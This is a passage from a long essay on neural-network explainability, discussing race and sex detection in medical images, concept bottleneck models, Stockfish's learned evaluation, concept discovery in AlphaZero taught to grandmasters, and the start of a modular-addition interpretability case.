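| Diagnoses | at most 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |

They also considered bone density, which is higher on average in Black patients and makes bones look brighter. Clipping the brightest parts of the chest X-rays left the AUC at 0.94 to 0.96. Among patients with no disease visible on the X-ray, the AUC was still above 0.91.

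However, a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75. Differences in disease may therefore matter more than the diagnoses alone suggest, or balancing the data may have left too few images for training.

### Blurred, filtered and cropped images

Gichoya and colleagues damaged the images in several ways to test whether the networks relied on one part of the body or one kind of detail, since removing it should then have made them fail. A low-pass filter keeps the broad areas of light and dark and removes fine detail, while a high-pass filter does the reverse. The networks did well on low-pass filtered images until these were very badly degraded, and they still did well on high-pass filtered images that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays.

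Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and the networks did better than chance even on images of 4 by 4 pixels. The AUC fell to between 0.74 and 0.80 on noisy images and to between 0.64 and 0.72 on blurred ones.

The researchers also divided each X-ray into nine squares. Removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases a single square was almost as good as the whole image. They then tried saliency maps, a post-hoc method that highlights the parts of an image that most influence the output. When they covered the highlighted parts, the AUC dropped but was still at least 0.67.

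So the explanation "the network looked at the collarbone" would be false, or at best a small part of the truth. Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate any feature responsible for the predictions. But their failure to find a description is limited evidence that none exists, because an ordinary cue can also be spread over a whole image. If an X-ray machine rendered one group's images with slightly different contrast, the difference would show up in every square.

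### Tracing part of the signal

Some of the signal does seem to be of this ordinary kind. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (*Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, 2023) counted how many pixels had each shade of grey in each of nearly 300,000 X-rays. The counts don't record where the pixels were, so nobody could use them to tell a lung from a shoulder. A model given only these counts could still distinguish Black patients from all other patients with an AUC of 0.77.

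Burns and colleagues point out that the counts still reflect body build to some extent, because a larger body absorbs more of the beam. When they used full images from a single model of scanner and held its voltage and exposure within fixed limits, the AUC was still 0.99, so differences between scanners can't fully explain the model's performance.

The patient's position may partly explain how a network detects race from a chest X-ray. In a standard chest X-ray the beam enters through the back, but for patients who are too ill to stand, staff often bring a portable machine to the bed and the beam enters through the front. If hospitals X-ray one racial group at the bedside more often than others, a network can use the look of a bedside image as a clue to race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that earlier research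 found that technical factors like this help networks detect race a great deal.

*RadDiff* (2026) describes a program that compares two sets of X-rays and lists the differences in words. Its makers trained a network to predict race, applied the program to the images the network was most confident about, and concluded that such predictions come largely from causes outside the body. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of heart ultrasound, had a similar result. Networks could predict age and sex from the videos, including those from other hospitals. They predicted race less accurately, and that accuracy did not carry over well to other hospitals. The researchers traced the predictions of race to other known differences between the groups of patients.

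Even when experts can name a cue, they can't always explain why it affects a model's prediction. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) used generated images to show experts what a race classifier responded to. One feature was the height of the collarbones relative to the top of the lungs. The higher they were, the less likely the classifier was to predict that the patient was Black. The experts considered two explanations, bedside X-rays, in which the collarbones appear higher, and curvature of the spine, but both would have had the opposite effect on the prediction. The height of a collarbone is easy to measure, but the pattern is nonintuitive in Selbst and Barocas's sense.

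These studies weaken the case as evidence for M2. Radiologists could already describe the cues found so far, such as the patient's position and the mix of greys, but nobody had connected them with race. Part of the signal may still have no counterpart in human concepts, but the parts that researchers can now name were also unnamed at first.

### Whether a diagnostic network uses race

Gichoya and colleagues worry that a network trained to find disease could also learn to detect race and diagnose patients differently because of it. Their experiments show that the images contain information about race, but not that diagnostic networks rely on it.

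Sutariya and Petersen tested how much of this information a diagnostic network keeps. They trained a network to detect diseases in 34,400 chest X-rays, froze it, and trained a small additional layer to predict race from the network's internal numbers. The AUC was 0.64, far below what networks trained specifically to detect race achieve. They cite Glocker and colleagues, who found about as much racial information in diagnostic networks as in a network trained on everyday photographs, which would mean that learning to diagnose adds little of it.

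Cropping the X-rays to a box around the lungs left the AUC for race at 0.64 at the original hospital. On X-rays from another hospital, cropping lowered the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 and hardly changed the AUC for disease, which went from 0.742 to 0.738. Blacking out everything except the lungs lowered the AUC for race further, to 0.57, but also lowered the AUC for disease to 0.70. The benefit of cropping is small, but it shows that engineers can sometimes reduce an unwanted pattern without being able to identify it.

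### Sex from photographs of the retina

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained a network to predict the patient's sex, among other things, from photographs of the back of the eye. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* lists the network's AUC for predicting sex as 0.97, after training on almost 1.8 million images. Eye doctors look at such photographs every day, but without special training they can only guess the patient's sex from them.

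Later networks confirmed the finding with somewhat lower accuracy. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that a network trained on 175,825 photographs from a British research database was right 86.5% of the time, and 78.6% of the time on photographs from elsewhere.

Saliency maps gave a first hint about how the networks make these predictions. In Poplin and colleagues' study, the maps highlighted the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) in 78% of the photographs and the blood vessels in 71%. But a map that highlights the blood vessels doesn't show which of their properties matters, such as their length, colour, angle or number.

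In 2023, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, set out a way to get from such hints to tested claims. It has four stages:

1. They trained a network to predict sex from 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes.
2. They studied visualisations of the network and wrote down 14 specific guesses, such as that men's retinal blood vessels are longer in total.
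3. They measured these features in 100 new photographs. Nine of the 14 differed significantly between men and women.
4. They measured the nine again in another 400 photographs, with a stricter test. Five differences held up.

In men, the blood vessels were longer, had more branches and nodes, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker.

The last stage is needed because testing many guesses produces false discoveries. If none of the 14 differences were real and each independent test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. Delavari and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier study that compared about 40 features in one set of photographs. For 40 tests, the same calculation gives 87%.

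They then taught the new features to 26 ophthalmologists in a short training session. Beforehand, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance or than a group of 31 people with no medical expertise. Afterwards they did much better, with an effect size of 2.63, so the average gain was more than two and a half times the typical variation in scores. The effect size measures how much they improved rather than how many eyes they classified correctly, so it can't be compared directly with the network's AUC. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), an earlier version of the study, gives that AUC as 0.79.

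A fairer comparison is between networks and simple models that use only named features. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, the 40-feature study, predicted the sex of young adults with an AUC of 0.78. It used a weighted sum of measurements such as the shape of the optic disc, the colour around it and the paths of the blood vessels. This AUC is about as good as that of Delavari and colleagues' network, but far below the 0.97 of the network trained on 1.8 million images. The datasets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that named features can account for a good part of the signal and that the best networks also use something else.

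The training experiment is evidence against a strict reading of M4, the premise that people can only follow explanations made of concepts they already have. The ophthalmologists learned to use patterns they had never looked for, much as chess players have learned new ideas from chess engines. But all five features consist of familiar properties like length, branching and darkness, so the doctors only had to learn where to apply concepts they already had.

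Delavari and colleagues used the visualisations as a source of ideas, then tested those ideas on eyes rather than on the network. The five differences taught the doctors something true and useful about men's and women's retinas. But the network may or may not rely on those differences, so they don't necessarily explain how it works.

### Building human concepts into the network

Instead of searching a finished network for human concepts, an engineer can force the network to use them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, divided a network into two parts. The first part, *g*, looks at the image *x* and gives a score to each concept on a fixed list. The second part, *f*, sees only those scores and makes the prediction:

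*ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*)).

One of their tasks was to grade the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3. Radiologists had already rated each X-ray on all ten concepts in the list, which included bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other task was to identify 200 species of birds from photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

There are several ways to train such a model. In independent training, *f* learns from the true concepts and *g* learns separately to predict them. In sequential training, *g* learns first, and *f* then learns from the scores that *g* produces. In joint training, both parts learn together, and the program minimises

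(error in the prediction) + λ × (total error in the concepts),

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. Koh and colleagues compared all three with a standard network that had no concepts:

| Model | Knees: typical error in the grade | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |

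For knees, using the concepts improved the predictions slightly, and the sequential model matched the standard network with only about a quarter of the training data. For birds, using the concepts lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points.

The knee task suits the method unusually well, though. Radiologists grade knees by looking at features like bone spurs, so the right answer is itself a human judgement based on roughly the same list of concepts. Koh and colleagues recommend the method for tasks like this, where experts define the answer in terms of standard concepts. Nobody could have written such a list for the retinal photographs before the networks showed that there was something to find.

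A doctor can also correct the model. If it has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur, she can change the bone spur score and see how the grade changes. In a simulation, replacing two of the ten scores with the radiologists' ratings reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

Koh and colleagues also tried to read the concepts out of the standard network, using weighted sums of its internal numbers to match the radiologists' ratings. The average correlation with the ratings was 0.72 for these sums, compared with 0.84 for the scores from the bottleneck models. So the standard network graded knees almost as accurately as the bottleneck models but represented the doctors' concepts less clearly. This supports M2 only modestly, because the concepts might have been present in a form that weighted sums don't capture.

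In a bottleneck model, the redundancy argument applies only to *f*, the part that grades the knee from the ten concepts. Once a radiologist has rated those concepts, she can grade the knee herself, so nobody needs *f*. But *g*, the part that finds a bone spur among thousands of pixels, is a neural network that nobody can write out as rules.

### Leakage

A score for "bone spur" often contains information about things other than bone spurs, although the method assumes it does not. Researchers call this leakage, and it can arise because the scores are numbers with many decimal places rather than yes or no.

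Suppose crows and ravens have the same values for all 112 attributes, so nobody could tell them apart from the list. In joint training, the network might learn to give "black wings" a score of 0.98 for crows and 0.93 for ravens. Then *f* can separate the species by checking whether the score is above 0.95. A person would read both scores as "yes, it has black wings" and could not tell how the model separated the birds. The explanation would look faithful but omit the small difference in scores that decided the answer.

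Joint training encourages this if λ is small. For birds, Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01, so each attribute counted for only a hundredth as much as the species. They note that joint training lets the model adjust the concepts to improve its predictions, which may be how the model closed most of the gap to the standard network. When they used the same low value for knees, replacing the model's scores with the correct ratings made its grades slightly worse, as one would expect if *f* had come to depend on something in the scores besides the concepts they were named after.

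*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) uses post-hoc methods to see which parts of an image affected each concept, and reports that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. For instance, a model might score wing colour from the beak if most red-winged birds in the training photographs also have a particular beak.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) raises this objection. Ordinary training requires each concept to be predictable from its own part of the network's internal representation, but it doesn't prevent that part from containing other information. The paper's proposed "minimal" model also requires each part to be predictable from its concept alone. In the bird example, "black wings: yes" can't predict both 0.98 and 0.93, so training would push the two scores together.

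A more open solution is to give the model a second path directly from the image to the prediction, so that it can use whatever the list leaves out. Koh and colleagues discuss this option and its drawback. If a doctor corrects the score for bone spurs, the second path may still respond to the feature that the model mistook for a bone spur.

By 2026, researchers were no longer limited to concepts that experts label by hand. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) cites models whose concepts come from a language model, methods for handling wrong corrections from experts, and ways to keep corrections useful when new images differ from the training data. In a hospital, whether these models help doctors make decisions matters more than the models' accuracy alone. A doctor who sees a list of familiar concepts may trust a prediction more, and if the concept scores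 leak, some of that trust is misplaced.

### Two markers for cancer

Suppose a program examines tissue under a microscope and can detect cancer using either of two markers. Marker A is a cluster of proteins that looks normal even to an experienced pathologist. Marker B is dark and misshapen, as people expect cancer to look. Marker A has an AUC of 0.99 and marker B has 0.989, and almost every cancerous sample contains both. A pathologist reviews the program, sees that it relies on A, and asks the engineers to make it rely on B.

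The difference is small but real. For a marker that is either present or absent, the AUC is

(share of cancers it detects + share of healthy samples it clears) ÷ 2.

If both markers detect 99% of cancers, A must clear 99% of healthy samples and B 98.8%. Among 1,000 healthy patients, A would give 10 false positives and B would give 12. If these figures are right and will stay right, a patient should prefer A, even though B looks more like cancer to the pathologist.

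Doctors have often made mistakes by trusting treatments that made sense in theory. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects examples from the debate. Doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs for irregular heartbeats, expecting to prevent deaths, but the drugs caused more of them. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible to keep cancer from coming back, until trials showed that the theory behind this was false.

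However, the patient needs to know whether the figures will hold for her. Suppose all the samples came from one hospital, which sent suspicious tissue to a separate laboratory, and a chemical used there produced marker A. Then A shows which laboratory handled the sample and has nothing to do with cancer. Similarly, *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes X-ray models for COVID-19 and for pneumonia that had learned to recognise where an image was taken.

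Testing on held-back patients from the same hospital would not reveal the problem, because their samples went through the same laboratories. At another hospital, A would be no better than a coin toss, with an AUC of 0.5. Let *q* be the chance that A is such an artefact, and suppose that B is certain to work everywhere. On average, the AUC of A at a new hospital would be

0.99 × (1 − *q*) + 0.5 × *q* = 0.99 − 0.49*q*.

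This falls below 0.989 when *q* exceeds about 0.002, so the patient should choose B if there is more than 1 chance in 490 that A is an artefact. When two markers are almost equally accurate, a slight doubt about one of them outweighs the difference in accuracy.

B could also be an artefact, so we need to compare how likely each marker is to be one. The pathologist's opinion is some evidence here, because she has seen tissue from many hospitals. If cancers at all of them had B's dark, misshapen look, she has evidence about B that the program's data did not contain. Her opinion would be much weaker evidence if B merely resembled a textbook picture.

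The best check is to test both markers on samples from other hospitals, which doesn't require anyone to understand A. Passing is good evidence but not proof. The networks that detect race also did well on X-rays from other hospitals, but some of their cues may still come from habits those hospitals share, such as which patients they X-ray in bed. Engineers can also keep checking B after the program goes into use. The two markers almost always occur together in cancerous tissue, so if a new hospital has many cancers with one marker and not the other, something is wrong.

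A works at the original hospital for as long as the hospital keeps the same laboratories and chemicals. But A appears in a patient's sample only because a doctor already found the tissue suspicious and sent it to the separate laboratory. The program's result would repeat that doctor's suspicion, and the patient's other doctors might mistake it for an independent second opinion.

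## Chess engines: learned evaluation, handwritten rules and new concepts

Chess programmers can measure how much playing strength a program loses when its evaluation is readable, whereas a pathologist who prefers a familiar marker to a slightly more accurate one can only estimate the harm to patients. The programmers make two versions of a program play each other thousands of times, as they have with Stockfish, a free chess engine whose developers replaced its handwritten evaluation with a neural network between 2020 and 2023.

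### How much strength the readable rules cost

A chess engine searches through possible moves and replies, and its evaluation scores each position where the search stops. Stockfish's developers originally wrote the evaluation by hand. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) lists the main parts of the evaluation in version 8, including material (the value of the pieces), pawn structure, king safety, mobility, threats and space. The program scored each part for White and for Black and took the difference. In an invented example, White gets +1.0 for an extra pawn, +0.3 for more mobile pieces and −0.6 for an exposed king, for a total of +0.7. The developers tuned the numbers by testing, so the rules were partly fitted to data, like SpamAssassin's points, but a player could still read every term and know what it was for.

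In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that could score positions in place of the handwritten rules. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the network takes basic inputs, such as where the pieces stand, and was trained on the evaluations of millions of positions that an engine had searched to a moderate depth. It can therefore estimate the result of such a search without running one. At first those evaluations presumably came from the handwritten rules, so the network may have learned some human chess knowledge from them.

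The search remained ordinary code that a programmer can read. Its method, alpha-beta, resembles the way CORELS discards rule lists. Suppose the program has found a move for White that guarantees at least +0.5. If Black's first reply to another move limits White to +0.2, the program can ignore Black's other replies, because White will not choose the second move.

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. If a player scores a share *s* of the available points, counting a draw as half, the difference in strength is

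*d* = 400 × log₁₀(*s*/(1 − *s*)).

Steppenwolf's forum thread *Why not yet a Stockfish 12 release?* reports a test of the new program against version 11, which had no network. The new program won 20,008 games, drew 27,725 and lost 2,129, which gave it 67.9% of the points and a lead of 130 Elo. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reports that the network also roughly halved the number of positions the engine could examine, to about 50 million a second. So the program became stronger by judging positions better, even though it examined fewer of them. Stockfish's notes for version 12 also credit related tuning of the whole engine, so the network was not responsible for all of the gain.

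Stockfish's developers deleted the handwritten evaluation in August 2023. By then it was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to project documentation quoted in a Lichess forum post, *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow*. With a gap that large, the stronger side scores about 81%. This gap probably exaggerates the disadvantage of readable rules, because the developers had little reason to keep improving rules they no longer relied on. The project reported that the first release without them, version 16.1, was up to 27 Elo points stronger than its predecessor, but that release also had improved networks.

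Human concepts have since returned in a smaller role. In 2026, Stockfish 18 gave the network extra inputs that record which pieces are under threat. People chose those inputs, but the network learns how to use them during training.

Premise R3 of the redundancy argument fails here. Skilled programmers spent years on a readable evaluation made of human concepts, and it still lost clearly to a learned one. Whether anyone needs the extra strength is a separate question, since engines built on human knowledge were already beating world champions in the 1990s. A club player who wants to know whether she blundered could get a good answer from either evaluation.

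The deleted rules had only partly explained the engine's moves. The old engine could report how many points it gave for king safety in one position, but it chose its moves by comparing millions of positions. People could read its code but could not follow the whole computation that led to a move, as with the exhaustive search program outside Michie's human window.

### Reading chess concepts from AlphaZero

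DeepMind's AlphaZero is a better test of whether a network will arrive at human concepts unaided, because its network started with random weights and learned chess only from games AlphaZero played against itself. The network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an expected result for the game. A separate search uses both to choose a move.

In the 2022 journal version of their study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in the network with linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum, like the learned spam filter, but its inputs are the numbers inside another network. Each of AlphaZero's 20 main layers turns a position into 16,384 numbers. If *z* is that list of numbers, the probe computes

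*g*(*z*) = *w* · *z* + *b*,

where *w* has one weight for each number and *b* is a constant. For a yes-or-no concept, such as whether a player is in check, the probe turns the sum into a probability. The researchers fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games, without changing AlphaZero, and tested it on others. They used such a simple formula, and penalised large weights, so that the probe would find information in the network and not work out the concept itself.

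The researchers scored most probes by *r*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. They repeated this for every layer and at many points during AlphaZero's million training steps. The concepts were the parts of Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation and 116 others that they programmed themselves, such as forks and pins.

Many of the concepts could be detected in AlphaZero's network. After 64,000 training steps, a probe on the tenth layer or any later one could predict Stockfish's total score with an *r*² above 0.75. Other probes could predict whether a player could capture the opponent's queen or was threatened with checkmate on the next move. A few concepts, mostly about pawns, were missing, though the penalty on the probes' weights may have made them harder to find.

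Most concepts were hard to read from the network until about 32,000 training steps, then became much clearer. The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation from six of Stockfish's concepts. Material and space mattered from about 2,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility mattered substantially only from about 32,000. The relative values of the pieces settled close to those beginners learn from books.

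The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik described a similar order after studying games between versions of AlphaZero, before he had seen the other results. The version at 32,000 training steps beat the one at 16,000 in all 100 games, and he attributed this to better evaluation of material. The next improvement he noticed was in king safety.

This is good evidence against the "therefore" in premise M2. AlphaZero's training did not reward it for resembling a human player, yet it learned many human chess concepts, presumably because they help to win games.

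But the match is incomplete. As AlphaZero got stronger, its internal numbers at first matched Stockfish's measure of threats more closely, then less closely. Among the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was most wrong, 12 had a prediction too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's search continues through a series of captures before it evaluates the position, so its evaluation can leave out a capture that is about to happen. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through the series, so its network apparently has to look ahead. The "evaluations" of two programs can therefore measure slightly different things.

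Most of the probes also stopped improving after about the tenth layer. The researchers broke the activity in later layers into components without using any human concepts, and most of those components remain unexplained.

### Finding a concept does not show that the network uses it

A probe can succeed because the network represents something that is only correlated with the concept. Suppose a network represents how many pieces are left on the board. Queens are usually captured as the game goes on, so a probe for "both queens are gone" would do fairly well even if the network didn't separately represent whether the queens were gone.

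The network may also contain a concept that has no effect on its moves. One of Stockfish's terms, imbalance, adjusts the material score for particular combinations of pieces. A probe could read imbalance from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last one, and it contributed almost nothing to predictions of AlphaZero's evaluation. The network may have used imbalance to compute something else, or it may not have used it at all.

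To find out whether a network uses a concept to choose its moves, researchers have to change the concept and see whether the moves change. McGrath and colleagues explain that this is difficult because chess concepts depend on each other, so it is often impossible to change one on the board without changing others. Changing the network's internal numbers instead can produce a combination that never occurs in real play, and the network's output may then mean little.

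Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) later tried the second approach in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, using puzzles grouped by strategic theme, with 100 positions for each theme. For each theme they found a direction in AlphaZero's internal numbers, meaning a list of weights like a probe's, and pushed the numbers slightly that way. AlphaZero then chose the intended moves more often, and the improvement was largest for the directions that best identified their theme in new positions. This is evidence that the network uses those directions, although pushing along one may change several related concepts at once.

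### Been Kim's two circles

The computer scientist Been Kim, who worked on both AlphaZero studies, pictures human and machine concepts as two overlapping circles, *H* and *M*. McGrath and colleagues' probes could find only concepts in the overlap, because someone had to program each concept before looking for it. Kim is more interested in the part of *M* outside *H*, which holds the concepts that machines have and people lack. Her usual example is move 37 in the second game that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, played against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move astonished experts, and Hewitt and colleagues, including Kim, write that people have yet to understand the general idea behind it.

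The picture's borders are too sharp, though it makes the mismatch argument easy to state. AlphaZero's counterpart to Stockfish's "threats" concept overlaps with it but isn't the same, so it is neither clearly inside nor clearly outside *H*. The part outside *H* also mixes two kinds of novelty, because Schut and colleagues count both knowledge that people lack and new ways of combining knowledge they have. The second kind should be much easier to teach.

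### Searching for concepts without names

Schut and colleagues tried to find concepts that AlphaZero uses but people don't know, and to teach them to people. They describe the full method in the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

They began by selecting difficult positions, keeping only those where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. The stronger version had probably learned late in training how to play these positions.

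For each position, AlphaZero's search provides the line of play it prefers and others that it considered and rejected. The researchers assumed that some concept explains the preference and that it corresponds to a direction *v* in the network's internal numbers. If *z*ₜ⁺ are those numbers after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *z*ₜ⁻ are the numbers after *t* moves of a rejected one, they looked for the *v* with the smallest total weight that satisfies

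*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every *t*.

(There has to be some gap between the two sides, since otherwise a *v* made up entirely of zeros would be the answer.)

Suppose a layer had only three numbers. After the first and second moves, they are (2, 5, 1) and (3, 6, 1) in the preferred line, and (2, 1, 1) and (4, 2, 1) in the rejected line. The direction (0, 1, 0) picks out the second number, which is 5 and then 6 in the preferred line but 1 and then 2 in the rejected one. The direction (1, 0, 0) fails because it gives 3 for the preferred line and 4 for the rejected line after the second move. A real layer has thousands of numbers, and each position has many rejected lines, which rule out more of the accidental directions. For plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers instead required the preferred line to give the lower number.

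Many of the resulting directions were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. One filter tested whether a concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero. For each candidate concept, the researchers collected positions that fitted it and chose as the student the latest version that agreed with the finished AlphaZero on fewer than 20% of them. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and they kept the concept only if its own positions taught the student more. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

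The novelty filter passed positions from AlphaZero's games and from human games through AlphaZero's network. The researchers counted a direction as new if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the patterns the network produced for AlphaZero's games than from those it produced for human games. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters.

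The novelty filter detects patterns that are less common in human games, but these patterns may not be new to humans. Players may know an idea and avoid it because it is risky. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty is partly subjective. They also could not check whether a concept was new by reading a description of it, because their method does not produce descriptions.

### Teaching four grandmasters

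The students in the final test were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all winners of world titles. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first attempted puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

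| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one of the early puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into pushing a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. In one line, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, and stands better because the pawn push has exposed Black's king. If the pawn had not moved, White would be lost. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the training and two of the four afterwards.

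Another grandmaster failed to learn a concept about gaining space instead of winning back material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one early puzzle but missed part of the plan behind it. In a later, new puzzle, the grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's move because Black seemed able to keep an extra pawn.

The study is very small. The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. If gains and losses were equally likely, eight or more gains out of ten changes would happen about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. But that standard error looks too small, because eight gains and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles give at least 0.32 by the usual formula. The average gain is still more than two and a half times 0.32,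 but the results come from only four people and are not independent.

A larger problem is that the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. The researchers did make this comparison when the student was a network, to check whether random positions would have taught it just as much. The four grandmasters may have learned only that the answer was often a slow, surprising move, and looked harder for one the second time. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, but think such experienced players are less likely to be affected. The scores may also understate what the players learned, because in the final stage they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

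### Is solving the puzzles the same as having the concept?

The final puzzles were new, so better scores are some evidence that the players could recognise the concepts in new positions. But every puzzle was an example of one of the concepts. Someone who has the concept of a fork can also tell when a position does not contain one, and the grandmasters never had to do this with the new concepts. A stricter test would mix positions from several concepts with ordinary ones and ask the players to sort them. Someone who had only learned to look for surprising moves would do badly at this.

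The players' comments are a different kind of evidence. One player explained that AlphaZero's bishop move was clever because it provoked the pawn, which then gave White something to attack. That reason is correct in ordinary chess terms, and the player clearly understood the move, but may not have seen what it had in common with the other puzzles for that concept. Schut and colleagues can describe the connection only loosely, and they admit that it may not be clear what makes these examples a single concept.

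Judging by this study, experts can probably learn something from a network's internal numbers before anyone has put it into words. Like the ophthalmologists' training with retinal photographs, this counts against a strict reading of M4. The study is weaker evidence that the grandmasters now share a concept with AlphaZero, because two people can agree on every puzzle for different reasons.

### Fazi's claim that there may be nothing to translate

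The philosopher Beatrice Fazi doubts that humans and machines can share concepts. In *Beyond Human* (Fazi, 2021) she argues that human abstraction and the abstraction of deep neural networks are incommensurable, meaning that no common standard exists for comparing them. Her examples include AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by playing itself, and a network that reads handwritten digits, like the one Burrell described. Fazi thinks that communicating an abstraction requires some shared experience, and that people share none with computers. She warns that researchers who open the black box may find "nothing to translate", because a human representation was never possible.

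AlphaZero is a difficult case for the strong form of this claim. A probe provides a limited common standard, since it measures how well a human concept can be recovered from the network's numbers. The grandmasters and AlphaZero also shared the board, the rules and the consequences of each move, which seems to have been enough for the grandmasters to learn from examples.

The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek mathematics, where the standard example is the side and the diagonal of a square. No unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. But we can still calculate the ratio of the diagonal to the side, about 1.414, to as many decimal places as we need. Similarly, a human description of AlphaZero could be inexact and still be useful.

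Fazi has a reply to this. She accepts that comparison is possible, though always incomplete, and follows the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn in distinguishing translation from interpretation. A term may have no equivalent in another language, but a foreigner can still learn to understand it. On this reading, the grandmasters were interpreting AlphaZero rather than translating it, which fits the study well. But this reading also makes her claim much less discouraging for people who want explanations, because they don't need a translation if they can learn the concept another way. Chess may make this unusually easy, since an expert can check an unfamiliar idea by playing out the moves.

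### Why the taught concepts cannot replace the engine

The grandmasters' lessons were useful, but they fell far short of a set of rules that could replace AlphaZero. After the training, the grandmasters still disagreed with AlphaZero on 27 of the 51 puzzles. Premise R1 requires a way to determine the best move in every position, and they had not learned one.

The researchers have an exact version of each concept, the direction *v*. But *v* cannot replace the network, because they can use it to score a position only after AlphaZero has turned that position into thousands of internal numbers.

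A programmer could try to write part of a lesson into an evaluation like Stockfish's old one by adding a readable term, such as a small bonus for provoking a pawn move near the enemy king. Stockfish's developers had been writing and tuning such terms for years when a network trained on millions of positions outperformed their handwritten evaluation.

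## Modular addition: a small network explained in full

Nobody can describe AlphaZero's network completely, but researchers have come much closer with a small network whose only task is to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. Ordinary code does this in one line, so the network is also a simple test of the redundancy argument.

### The task and the network

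Addition modulo *P* means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by *P*. A clock adds modulo 12. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 13 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 1. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses the prime number 113 for *P*, so 70 + 60 gives 17, the remainder when 130 is divided by 113.

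They trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, with only one layer. It receives *a* and *b* as arbitrary labels, so nothing in the input indicates that 70 is one more than 69. The calculation has four stages:

1. The network looks up a list of 128 numbers for each label.
2. An "attention" step combines the lists for *a* and *b* into one.
3. Each of 512 hidden units computes a weighted sum of the combined list and replaces the result with zero if it is negative.
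4. Further weighted sums turn the hidden units' outputs into a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The highest score wins.

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the researchers trained the network on 30% of them. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking". The network could not have answered sums it hadn't seen from memory, so it must have learned some general procedure.

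### Addition as rotation

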